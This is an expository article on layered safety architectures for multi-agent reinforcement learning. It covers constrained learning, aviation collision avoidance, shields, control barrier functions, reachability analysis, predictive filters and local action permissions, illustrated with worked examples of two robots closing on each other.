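# Layered safety architectures for multi-agent reinforcement learning under partial observation and uncertain dynamics

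## The setting: learning teams, hard safety rules and layers of protection

A layered safety architecture for multi-agent reinforcement learning is a control design for teams of robots, drones or vehicles. The team does its task using policies learned by trial and error, while separate mechanisms keep the agents from colliding or breaking other safety rules. The central mechanism is the safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes only those that could lead to a violation. Some designs add a layer that steers the team away from situations the filter cannot resolve, or a simple fallback controller for emergencies. The field draws on machine learning, control theory and formal verification, and takes the idea of layers from aviation.

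### Learning to act, alone and in a team

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from reward. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, while the surroundings move to a new state. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action; today it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

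$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the agent sees the whole state, and the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

In a team, several agents act at the same moment and each usually sees only part of the scene. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by the following elements, with delivery drones here as the example:

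- $\mathbb{I}$, the set of $n$ agents: the drones.
- $\mathbb{S}$, the set of states, with a distribution $b_0$ over starting states. A state holds the true positions and velocities of all the drones.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$, the actions open to agent $i$, such as turning or hovering. One action from each agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a}=\langle a_1,\dots,a_n\rangle$.
- $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This is the model of the dynamics.
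- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$, the observations agent $i$ can receive, such as the positions of neighbours within sensor range.
- $O(\mathbf{a},s',\mathbf{o})$, the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
- $\mathcal{H}$, the number of steps until the end (the horizon), and $\gamma$, the discount factor.

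No agent observes the state directly. Agent $i$ follows a local policy $\pi_i$, which maps the history of its own actions and observations to its next action. The history matters because a drone that saw a neighbour pass behind a building two seconds ago should fly differently from one that saw nothing, even if their current observations are the same. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

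Finding the best set of local policies is extremely hard. With four agents, four actions and five observations per agent, and histories of ten steps, the number of possible joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Practical algorithms look for good policies rather than optimal ones, so a safety proof about the optimal policy may not hold for the one that training produces.

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training normally takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's observations. Often a central critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward, guides the updates of all the local policies. The critic is not used after training, when each agent acts on its own history. A safety mechanism that depends on the full state can therefore work well in the simulator but be impossible to run on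 the deployed team.

### Two meanings of "safe"

For a robot team the typical safety rule is a minimum distance. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, write it as

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(s^{(i)}(t),s^{(j)}(t)\big)\ \ge\ r_{\text{safety}}\quad\text{for all } i\neq j \text{ and all } t\ge 0.$$

No two agents may ever come closer together than $r_{\text{safety}}$. Such a rule is state-wise, meaning that it must hold in every state the team passes through, so a single breach during a flight violates it.

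Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker notion. A constrained MDP adds to the ordinary MDP a cost function $C$ and a limit $d$, and a policy is acceptable if its expected cumulative cost, $J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t]$, is at most $d$. In the state-wise version, which Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out formally, the cost has to stay within its limit at every step of every trajectory. A small calculation shows the gap. Let the cost be 1 for each step at which two drones collide and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and a limit of 0.1 per flight:

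- 95 flights in 100 have no collision, and 5 have one collision step each.
- The average cost is 5/100 = 0.05, so the policy meets the limit, and five flights have ended in a crash.

Tightening the limit makes collisions rarer, but only a limit of zero rules them out. If costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have zero probability, so the cumulative limit is equivalent to the state-wise rule. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this way of turning a state-wise rule into a cumulative one. Constrained learning can therefore express a hard rule, but it is difficult to train a policy that obeys it.

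### Penalties and cost budgets

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to penalize each one in the reward. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents that move left and right on a small grid. Each earns 10 for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for a collision. The agents have to explore to learn what their actions do, so they collide during training, and if they are physical robots, each collision may break something.

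A trained agent may still break the rule when the reward outweighs the penalty. An agent that collides once and then reaches its goal nets 9, which is far better than staying put. The designer can raise the penalty, and at some finite value the optimal policy does respect the rule. But Garg and colleagues point out that very large penalties make the reward more variable and the learning worse, and training may not reach the optimal policy in any case. They also collect results from navigation studies that used such penalties. The studies reported no violations with few agents, but violation rates passed 3 per cent with eight agents in one study and with twenty in another.

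Constrained multi-agent learning lets the training process set the price. In the Lagrangian method the algorithm maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost. It rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below. In the multi-agent version that *SafeDiSTL* (2026) sets out, the algorithm estimates for each step how far the reward and the cost exceed what it expected, $A_R$ and $A_C$, and reinforces the agents' actions according to $A_R-\lambda A_C$.

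The weak point is that $\lambda$ takes time to settle. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that agents violate the constraint while they learn if $\lambda$ starts too low, and learn slowly if it starts too high. Choi and colleagues add that suboptimal policies and inaccurate multipliers often make training unstable. The problem is worse when the cost limit is zero, because measured cost can't fall below zero and so the usual update never lowers the multiplier.

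Even when the method works as intended, the policy tends to incur as much cost as the limit allows. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports experiments in which several agents share control of one simulated robot's joints. On the two tasks with an "Ant" body, mean cost was zero after 100,000 interactions, then grew as the policy used the remaining room under the limit to gain more reward. On one of these tasks, mean cost exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions before falling back below it.

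Some constrained methods come with proofs. For MACPO, a multi-agent algorithm that Gu and colleagues published in 2023 and that researchers still use as a baseline, a theorem guarantees that each update improves the reward and keeps the cost within its limit. The theorem requires a safe starting policy, known value functions (the exact expected reward and cost from each state) and an exact solution to an optimisation problem at every update. Garg and colleagues observe that the working implementation approximates the value functions and the optimisation. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) adds that the method takes no account of the agents' local observations. These limitations may help explain the 2026 experiments, in which MACPO was within the cost limits on all three tasks after one million interactions, at very low reward, but on only one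 after ten million.

The usual practice is to send the same cost signal to every agent, including those that had nothing to do with a near miss. *SafeDiSTL* instead attributes shares of the cost to individual agents. Better attribution may well help learning, but the agents still learn only to stay within a cost budget.

Constrained learning has the advantage of needing no model of how the agents move. Safety filters generally need one, but they act on every action, during training as well as after it. Amato likewise distinguishes constrained methods, which bound an expected cost and so still allow individual violations, from the two main families of filter, shields for discrete actions and barrier filters for continuous ones, which block unsafe actions at each step.

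### How aviation layers its protection

Aviation relies on several layers of protection to keep aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three. The first, strategic separation, works through airspace design and flight planning. For example, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second, tactical separation, consists mainly of instructions from air traffic controllers. The last, collision avoidance, is an onboard system that is most active in the final minute before a predicted collision.

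The onboard layer exists because the other two sometimes failed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces its history in the United States. A collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956 and led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration and to better airspace design and traffic control. Airliners still collided with other aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and over Cerritos, California, in 1986. These two accidents persuaded Congress that aircraft needed a safety system independent of air traffic controllers.

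The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a safety net against mid-air collisions. It assumes that both aircraft will continue in straight lines, and estimates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both values are small, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with five seconds for the pilot to react, and selects the direction that gives more separation. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room, and announces it to the pilot. In simulation studies cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both carried it and both crews complied.

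All of this depends on a single predicted future. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb followed a conflicting instruction from air traffic control instead, so both aircraft descended and collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that a timely reversal of the advice to the compliant crew would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic of the time did not produce one.

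The successor system, ACAS X, takes uncertainty into account from the start. Its designers model an encounter as an MDP. For vertical manoeuvres the state has five parts: the relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A collision carries a large cost and an alert a small one. A computation on the ground works backwards from the moment of possible collision and fills a table with the expected cost $Q(s,a)$ of each advisory $a$ in each state $s$. In flight the sensors are noisy, so the system keeps a belief $b$, here a probability distribution over states, and once per second it selects the advisory with the lowest average cost:

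$$a^*=\arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

This is an approximate solution to a partially observable MDP, the single-agent counterpart of the Dec-POMDP. RTCA, the American body that drafts avionics standards, accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

Each layer is designed on assumptions about the one above it, which the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, sets out in its operational concept for air traffic management. Strategic measures reduce the need for tactical separation, so the tactical layer can be designed for a manageable number of conflicts. The onboard layer must be designed on the assumption that tactical separation has failed. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains that it therefore must not depend on the equipment that separation uses. Designers of the tactical layer may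 not rely on collision avoidance to meet their safety requirement, because ICAO leaves it out of the calculation of how safe separation has to be. ICAO also requires the two layers to be compatible, which they were not at Überlingen.

Choi and colleagues point out that the onboard systems TCAS and ACAS X rely on conflicts involving no more than two aircraft, which planning at higher layers usually ensures. Both systems have procedures for several intruders, but these start from advice or costs calculated separately for each intruder.

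According to Katz and colleagues, jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Better radar, procedures and training also contributed, so we can't tell from this figure how much any one layer reduced the risk.

### What is harder for a learning team

In the learning version of this design, the policies can do much of the strategic work, and a safety filter replaces the last layers. The filter changes the action directly, whereas TCAS only advises a pilot. Adapting the design to learning creates three difficulties.

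Safety depends on the joint action, meaning the combination of actions that all the agents take at once. When the two agents on the grid are side by side and the right-hand one moves left, they collide if the other stays where it is but not if it also moves left. A list of safe actions for one agent can therefore be correct only under some assumption about its neighbour. TCAS handles the two-aircraft case by having the aircraft with the lower transponder address choose first and send the other an instruction such as "do not climb". The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

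The agents also observe different things. Two drones in the same encounter may have different estimates of every drone's position, and a third drone may be visible to only one of them. If each runs its own filter on its own observations, the filters can permit actions that look safe from each drone's estimates but together cause a collision.

The model of the dynamics is also imperfect. Every filter depends on a prediction of what an action will lead to, and wind, a heavy load or an unexpected move by a neighbour can make that prediction wrong. For example, TCAS was designed on the assumption that a pilot would respond after five seconds with a steady acceleration in the advised direction, but one of the crews in the Überlingen collision flew the opposite way.

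## How a safety filter decides which actions to allow

A safety filter has to evaluate an action by what can happen after it. Two robots driving towards each other may be metres apart but already moving too fast to stop in time, so a filter that only compared their current distance with the minimum allowed distance would intervene too late. The methods for looking ahead are easiest to understand when one decision maker sees the whole state, has an exact model of the dynamics and can change any part of the joint action. The team can then be treated as a single agent, so single-agent methods apply directly.

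### Safe sets and forward invariance

A rule such as the minimum distance divides states into permitted and forbidden ones, but some permitted states lead to a violation whatever the agents do next. A safe set contains only states from which some choice of actions keeps the system within the rule forever. The filter makes such a set forward invariant, meaning that it keeps the system inside the set once it is there, so even a badly trained policy can't cause a violation.

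Most systems have many safe sets. For a team of ground robots, one consists of the states in which all the robots are standing still, far enough apart, but a filter that kept the team in that set would never let it move. The largest safe set, called the viability kernel, contains all the others. A filter built on a smaller set is just as safe but less permissive, because it blocks some harmless actions.

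One small example can illustrate every kind of filter. Two robots drive towards each other along a line and must stay at least 1 m apart. Each has a top speed of 1 m/s and can speed up or brake at 0.5 m/s², the limits Choi and colleagues set for small Crazyflie drones in their 2025 work on layered safety. The gap therefore closes at up to 2 m/s, and the closing speed can change by up to 1 m/s per second.

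### Shields: working backwards from the bad states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) introduced shields to reinforcement learning by adapting an earlier technique for enforcing safety rules on a running system. The designer supplies the safety rule and a finite model, or abstraction, of the environment. For each state and action, the model lists the possible next states but not their probabilities. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes the model as an MDP with its probabilities replaced by possibilities, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one.

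The computation starts from the set $W_0$ of all states that obey the rule. It then removes every state in which each available action might lead out of the set:

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \text{some action } \mathbf{a} \text{ has all its possible next states in } W_k\,\}.$$

Removing states can make others that depended on them unsafe, so the computation repeats this step until nothing changes, which always happens eventually because the model is finite. The remaining states form the model's largest safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks among the possible outcomes. This set is the game's winning region.

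For the two robots, let the gap take values in steps of half a metre up to 10 m and let the closing speed be 0, 1 or 2 m/s, which gives 63 states. Once per second the decision maker lowers the closing speed by 1 m/s, keeps it or raises it by 1 m/s. During that second the gap shrinks by the average of the old and new speeds. The computation then finishes after two rounds of removals:

| Closing speed | Smallest gap at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
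|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 2.5 m | 3 m |

If the robots are 2.5 m apart and closing at 2 m/s, braking for one second leaves them exactly 1 m apart, the minimum the rule allows, so the first round keeps this state. But they are then still closing at 1 m/s and can't avoid a violation, so the second round removes it.

The shield permits an action if every possible next state is in the surviving set. When the robots are 3 m apart and closing at 1 m/s, they may brake or hold their speed but not accelerate, because accelerating would leave them 1.5 m apart and closing at 2 m/s a second later. That state breaks no rule yet, but the table shows that no sequence of actions from there is guaranteed to avoid breaking one later.

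Rules can also depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. A small state machine encodes the rule by tracking how long ago the valve last moved, and the algorithm combines it with the tank model into a game with 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the model treats any level above 99 as too full.

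A preemptive shield acts before the policy chooses, giving it a list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield acts after the policy chooses and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with a policy that has finished training, and the policy needs no information about the shield. However, the replacement action may be a poor one for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the policy submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action.

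An unsafe joint action usually has several safe replacements. The centralised shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues selects one that changes the actions of as few agents as possible. On their small grid, if the right-hand agent tries to move into a cell where its neighbour is staying put, the shield makes the right-hand agent stay put too.

Brorholt and colleagues note that one shield permits every action that any valid shield permits. The construction above produces this most permissive shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Both results are relative to the model. If a coarse abstraction merges a harmless situation with a dangerous one, the shield has to treat both as dangerous.

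A coarse model takes much less computation, however. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learns to drive around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The shield receives only which side has a wall less than 60 pixels away, and computing the shield took two seconds. The car never crashed during training with the shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without it.

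The number of states limits this approach. If each variable has 20 values, four variables give 160,000 states and eight give 25.6 billion. Brorholt and colleagues state that the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues report that, for their centralised shield, it also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Barrier filters: limiting how fast the margin shrinks

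Robots and drones usually have continuous actions such as velocities or accelerations. A barrier filter measures the margin of safety with a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the chosen set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to a theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s, under which the set is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any point on the boundary, provided the slope of $h$ is not zero there.

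This condition says nothing about the interior, so a filter based on it alone would do nothing until the last moment. Some earlier methods required that $h$ never decrease anywhere. That is safe but far too strict, since two robots could then never come any closer than they already were. A control barrier function (CBF) allows the margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. In its simplest form the condition is

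$$\dot h(s,\mathbf{a})\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes under joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and the gain $\alpha>0$ sets how quickly the margin may shrink. More generally, any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero can replace $\alpha h$. The function $h$ is a CBF if some available action satisfies the condition in every state of the set.

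If the actions always satisfy the condition, the margin at time $t$ is at least $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so it can approach zero but never become negative. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the set. If noise pushes the system out, $h$ is negative and the right-hand side of the condition is positive, so the margin must grow and the system returns. The condition is also no stricter than necessary, because if any smooth controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, then $h$ meets the general form of the condition.

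The filter should change the policy's proposal, $\mathbf{a}_{\text{prop}}$, as little as possible. Many robots have dynamics of the form $\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,\mathbf{a}$, in which the action enters linearly. The filter can then solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{a}}\ \|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,\mathbf{a}\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s).$$

The filter chooses an action by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. If the proposed action already satisfies the safety condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that does. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

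Suppose first that the two robots can change speed instantly, so their actions are their speeds $a_1$ and $a_2$ towards each other. They are 3 m apart, and the gain is 0.5 per second.

- The margin is the gap minus the minimum distance: $h=3-1=2$ m.
- The margin shrinks at the closing speed: $\dot h=-(a_1+a_2)$.
- The condition is therefore $a_1+a_2\le 0.5\times 2=1$ m/s.
- Each policy proposes 1 m/s, a closing speed of 2 m/s. The nearest permitted pair is 0.5 m/s each.

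If the policies keep proposing full speed, the gap falls to about 1.74 m after two seconds and then approaches 1 m without reaching it. The filter would start to reduce the closing speed of 2 m/s at a gap of 2 m if the gain were 2 per second, and at 5 m if it were 0.5 per second. A higher gain therefore lets the policies act freely for longer, but the filter then intervenes more sharply.

The smallest change to the joint action is not always the fairest one. When the robots are 2 m apart, the permitted closing speed is 0.5 m/s. If one robot proposes 1 m/s toward the other, and the other proposes to stand still, the same program slows the first to 0.75 m/s and makes the second back away at 0.25 m/s. The permitted closing speed can be divided in other ways, and the choice becomes important when each robot has to decide for itself.

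### Why distance alone is not a valid barrier

With the braking limit of 0.5 m/s² restored for each robot, the two together can reduce their closing speed $v$ by at most 1 m/s every second, so they need at least $v^2/2$ metres to stop. At 2 m/s that is 2 m, so robots 3 m apart can just stop at the minimum distance of 1 m if both brake fully at once. If they are 2.9 m apart, even full braking leaves them only 0.9 m apart, although the distance barrier starts with a margin of 1.9 m. The states with a gap of at least 1 m are therefore not a safe set, and their margin is not a valid CBF for any gain.

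The quadratic program also fails here for a more basic reason. The robots now control their accelerations, but the rate at which the gap closes depends only on their current speeds. The action does not appear in $\dot h$, so the program cannot change $\dot h$ by choosing a different action.

One remedy is a higher-order CBF, as Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, explain. The original condition becomes a new margin,

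$$\psi=\dot h+\alpha h,$$

and the filter keeps both $h$ and $\psi$ from becoming negative. It does so by applying a barrier condition to $\psi$, whose rate of change does depend on acceleration. For the two robots, with a gain of 0.5, $\psi\ge 0$ means $v\le 0.5\,(d-1)$, where $d$ is the gap. To stay within this bound at its edge, the robots have to reduce their closing speed at a rate of $0.5\,v$. At their top closing speed of 2 m/s this is 1 m/s², exactly what their brakes can deliver.

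The hand-made barrier works, but partly by luck. If the robots could close at 4 m/s, it would require 2 m/s² of braking, and the program would have no solution. The barrier is also conservative, because at 3 m it permits a closing speed of only 1 m/s, although the robots could stop in time from 2 m/s. Input limits, the bounds on what the actuators can do, are a well-known difficulty for barriers designed by hand.

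### Computing the barrier by reachability analysis

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, computes the largest safe set and takes the input limits into account. It assigns to each state the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it behaves as well as possible from now on:

$$V(s)=\max_{\mathbf{a}(\cdot)}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell\big(s(t)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the margin at one moment, for example the gap minus 1 m, and the maximum is over all future courses of action. Some course of action avoids a violation forever if and only if $V(s)\ge 0$.

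For most systems no formula for $V$ exists, and a computer finds it on a grid of states. It starts with $V_0=\ell$ and repeatedly applies

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{\mathbf{a}}V_k(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state a short moment later under action $\mathbf{a}$. The value of a state can't exceed its present margin, nor the best value the system can reach from it. As the time step goes to zero, this update turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. It is the same backward computation as for a shield, with a number of metres in place of "safe" or "unsafe". The method can also allow for disturbances, by assuming that they always push in the worst direction.

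The two robots are simple enough for a formula. While they approach each other,

$$V=(d-1)-\frac{v^2}{2},$$

which is the margin left after full braking. At 3 m and 2 m/s the value is zero, and at 2.9 m it is −0.1. The boundary $V=0$ passes through 3 m for 2 m/s and 1.5 m for 1 m/s, the same limits as in the shield's table.

A common filter lets the policy act until $V$ is close to zero, then switches to the best evasive action. The robots would drive at full speed up to 3 m and then brake as hard as they can. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that this switching makes the motion jerky and is sensitive to errors in the computed slope of $V$. Always taking the best evasive action would be smoother but much too cautious, since that action never lets $V$ decrease.

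The 2021 paper therefore combines the two methods in a control barrier-value function (CBVF). Over a planning period of length $T$ and without disturbances, its definition is

$$B_\alpha(s)=\max_{\mathbf{a}(\cdot)}\ \min_{0\le t\le T}\ e^{\alpha t}\,\ell\big(s(t)\big).$$

$B_\alpha$ is the largest number for which the system can keep its margin above $B_\alpha e^{-\alpha t}$ throughout the period, so its calculation already includes the exponential decay that a CBF permits. The factor $e^{\alpha t}$ is always positive, so multiplying the margin by it does not change whether the margin is safe. The states with $B_\alpha\ge 0$ are therefore the largest set from which safety is possible over the period, whatever the gain. In this set, some action within the input limits always satisfies the barrier condition.

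Choi and colleagues, in the 2025 work, use the long-run value function without the exponential factor as their barrier, and call it a CBVF as well. It qualifies wherever it has a well-defined slope, because the best action never lets it decrease. For the two robots, let $u$ be their combined braking in m/s². The barrier condition $\dot V\ge -0.5\,V$ then becomes

$$u\ \ge\ 1-\frac{0.5\,V}{v}.$$

At 2 m/s, the filter requires no braking at a gap of 7 m, braking of 0.5 m/s² at 5 m, and the full 1 m/s² at 3 m. The required braking increases gradually as the gap shrinks, and inside the safe set it never exceeds what the robots can deliver.

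The drawback of this method is the amount of computation it requires. In their 2025 work, Choi and colleagues describe an encounter between two air taxis with five variables: the relative position in two dimensions, the relative heading and the two speeds. Computing the value function took under an hour on one graphics processor. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid has about 310 million points. Adding a third air taxi increases this to nine variables and about 2 quadrillion points. Garg and colleagues conclude in their survey that the method can't handle the joint state of a team, and that researchers instead apply it to pairs of agents. A filter then has to satisfy several pairwise constraints at once, which may not be possible.

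The same survey describes two other ways to obtain a barrier. Sum-of-squares optimisation finds barriers automatically, but only for polynomial dynamics, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the degree of the polynomials. Neural networks can also be trained to satisfy the barrier condition, but Choi and colleagues note in the 2025 work that these come without a firm guarantee.

### Predictive filters: keeping a way out

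Shields and reachability analysis classify every state before the system starts. A predictive filter examines only the state that the proposed action would lead to. It accepts the action if the system could still get to safety from there.

At each step, the predictive safety filter plans a sequence of $N$ actions. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one, and the sequence must obey the safety rule throughout and end in a known safe set, such as all robots standing still far enough apart. The filter carries out the first action and then plans again. The rest of the earlier plan still leads to the safe set, so the next planning problem always has a solution. Garg and colleagues describe a version for robot teams that drops the condition on the final state, which makes the problem a simple quadratic program. Its developers never encountered an unsolvable step in their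 hardware experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a solution always exists.

Model predictive shielding replaces the search with a single simulation. The designer provides a backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible. At each step the filter

1. computes the next state under the learned policy;
2. simulates the backup policy from that state onwards;
3. accepts the learned policy's action if the simulated system stays within the rule and comes to rest, and otherwise carries out the backup action.

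A state is recoverable if the backup policy succeeds from it. The recoverable states form a safe set, although the filter never computes the whole set. If the present state is recoverable, one step of the backup policy leads to another recoverable state, so the filter always has an acceptable action.

The two robots are again 3 m apart and closing at 1 m/s. Their policies propose raising the closing speed to 2 m/s over the next second. The gap would then be 1.5 m, but the robots would need another 2 m to stop, so model predictive shielding rejects the proposal and both robots brake to a standstill. This is more than safety requires. A predictive safety filter, which looks for the smallest change to the proposed action, would let the closing speed rise to about 1.3 m/s. Model predictive shielding produces a less suitable action but needs much less computation.

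Treating a team as one large agent makes this overreaction worse, because one robot in danger forces the whole team to brake. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019), short for multi-agent model predictive shielding, changed the method so that only some agents switch to the backup. It first simulates one step in which every agent follows its learned policy, followed by the backup. If some agents are not recoverable, it switches them to the backup for the coming step and simulates again.

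The algorithm must repeat its check because one agent's evasive action can endanger another. In an example from the paper, the middle of three robots is about to hit an obstacle. If it brakes, the robot on the right will run into it, so in the second round the algorithm makes that robot brake too. The robot on the left continues to follow its learned policy. If the algorithm finds a problem in a round but no further agent to switch, it switches every agent. Switching every agent is always safe, so a team that starts in a recoverable state remains safe forever.

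Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where three or four agents had to reach their goals among three or four obstacles. The learned policies had been trained with a penalty for collisions. With four agents and four obstacles, an agent following its learned policy completed less than half of its episodes without a violation. No agent committed a violation in any of 500 episodes with MAMPS, or when all agents switched together. But agents reached their goals far more often with MAMPS than when they all switched together, in many cases about ten times as often. The success rate with MAMPS was close to that of the unfiltered policies for three agents but well below it for four, probably because more encounters between agents led to more braking.

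The guarantee depends on the backup policy and on the simulation. Braking to a standstill suits ground robots and hovering drones, but the air taxis that Choi and colleagues model in the 2025 work have to fly at 30 m/s or more to stay in the air, so they would need some other manoeuvre that is safe indefinitely. The simulation also has to run long enough. In these tests, MAMPS looks 120 steps of 0.025 time units ahead, exactly the time an agent needs to stop from top speed. Because the method simulates only one future, the proof covers only deterministic dynamics.

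### What each method has to compute

| | Shield | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A finite model and the safe set of all its states | A valid barrier, by hand or by reachability analysis | A backup policy or terminal safe set |
| At every step | Look up the permitted actions | Solve a small quadratic program | Simulate the backup, or plan a trajectory |
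| Growth with the number of state variables | Exponential, before deployment | Exponential for reachability on a grid; the program at each step stays small | No grid; the work depends on the length of the simulation or the size of the planning problem |
| Safe set | The largest one for the model | The largest one with reachability; often smaller by hand | The states from which the backup or a plan of limited length succeeds |

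A shield or a precomputed barrier is quick to apply, so it suits small drones with weak processors. Both are practical for systems with few variables, or for larger ones when a coarse model or simple dynamics capture everything relevant to safety. For other large systems, computing either one before deployment quickly becomes impossible. A predictive filter avoids this advance computation but needs more computation at every step, and its backup or planning horizon limits how permissive it can be.

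A predictive filter also needs more computation as the number of agents grows. An exhaustive search for the smallest group of agents to switch would test up to $2^n$ combinations for $n$ agents, or 1,024 for ten robots. The step-by-step search in MAMPS needs at most 11 simulations for ten robots, though it may switch more robots than necessary. Both searches need a central computer that has every robot's state and learned policy and can send each robot its action in time.

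## Turning joint safety into permissions for each agent

A central computer can check whether a joint action is safe, but agents that choose separately each need a local permission, which is the set of actions an agent may choose from without consulting the others. The team can then take any combination of permitted actions, so every combination must be safe. This requirement usually rules out some safe joint actions. To isolate that loss, we assume for now that all the agents share the information that matters for safety, such as every robot's position and speed, except what the others are about to do.

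### What independent permissions lose

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem to two agents with two actions each. Picture two robots on either side of a doorway that is wide enough for one. Action 0 is to wait and action 1 is to enter. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, so the safe joint actions are

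$$\{(0,0),\ (1,0),\ (0,1)\}.$$

The team may earn the highest reward from (1,0), perhaps because robot 1 carries the urgent delivery. A central shield keeps this action available because it permits all three safe joint actions.

The most cautious local permissions, or masks, contain only actions that are safe whatever the teammate does. Robot 1 may not enter because robot 2 might enter too, and robot 2 may not enter for the same reason. Each mask is therefore {0}, so both robots wait forever.

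A better choice is to let robot 1 enter or wait and make robot 2 wait. The permitted joint actions are then {0,1} × {0}, which contains (0,0) and (1,0). This product set is maximal, because allowing robot 2 to enter would also permit the unsafe action (1,1). It includes the best joint action, (1,0), but excludes (0,1), which is permitted if the robots' roles are swapped to give {0} × {0,1}. No safe product set contains both (1,0) and (0,1), since it would also have to contain (1,1).

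Giving each robot every action that occurs in some safe joint action does not guarantee safety, as Brorholt and colleagues show with the same four combinations. Each robot's two actions both occur in safe combinations, so each robot would be allowed both, and the robots could collide.

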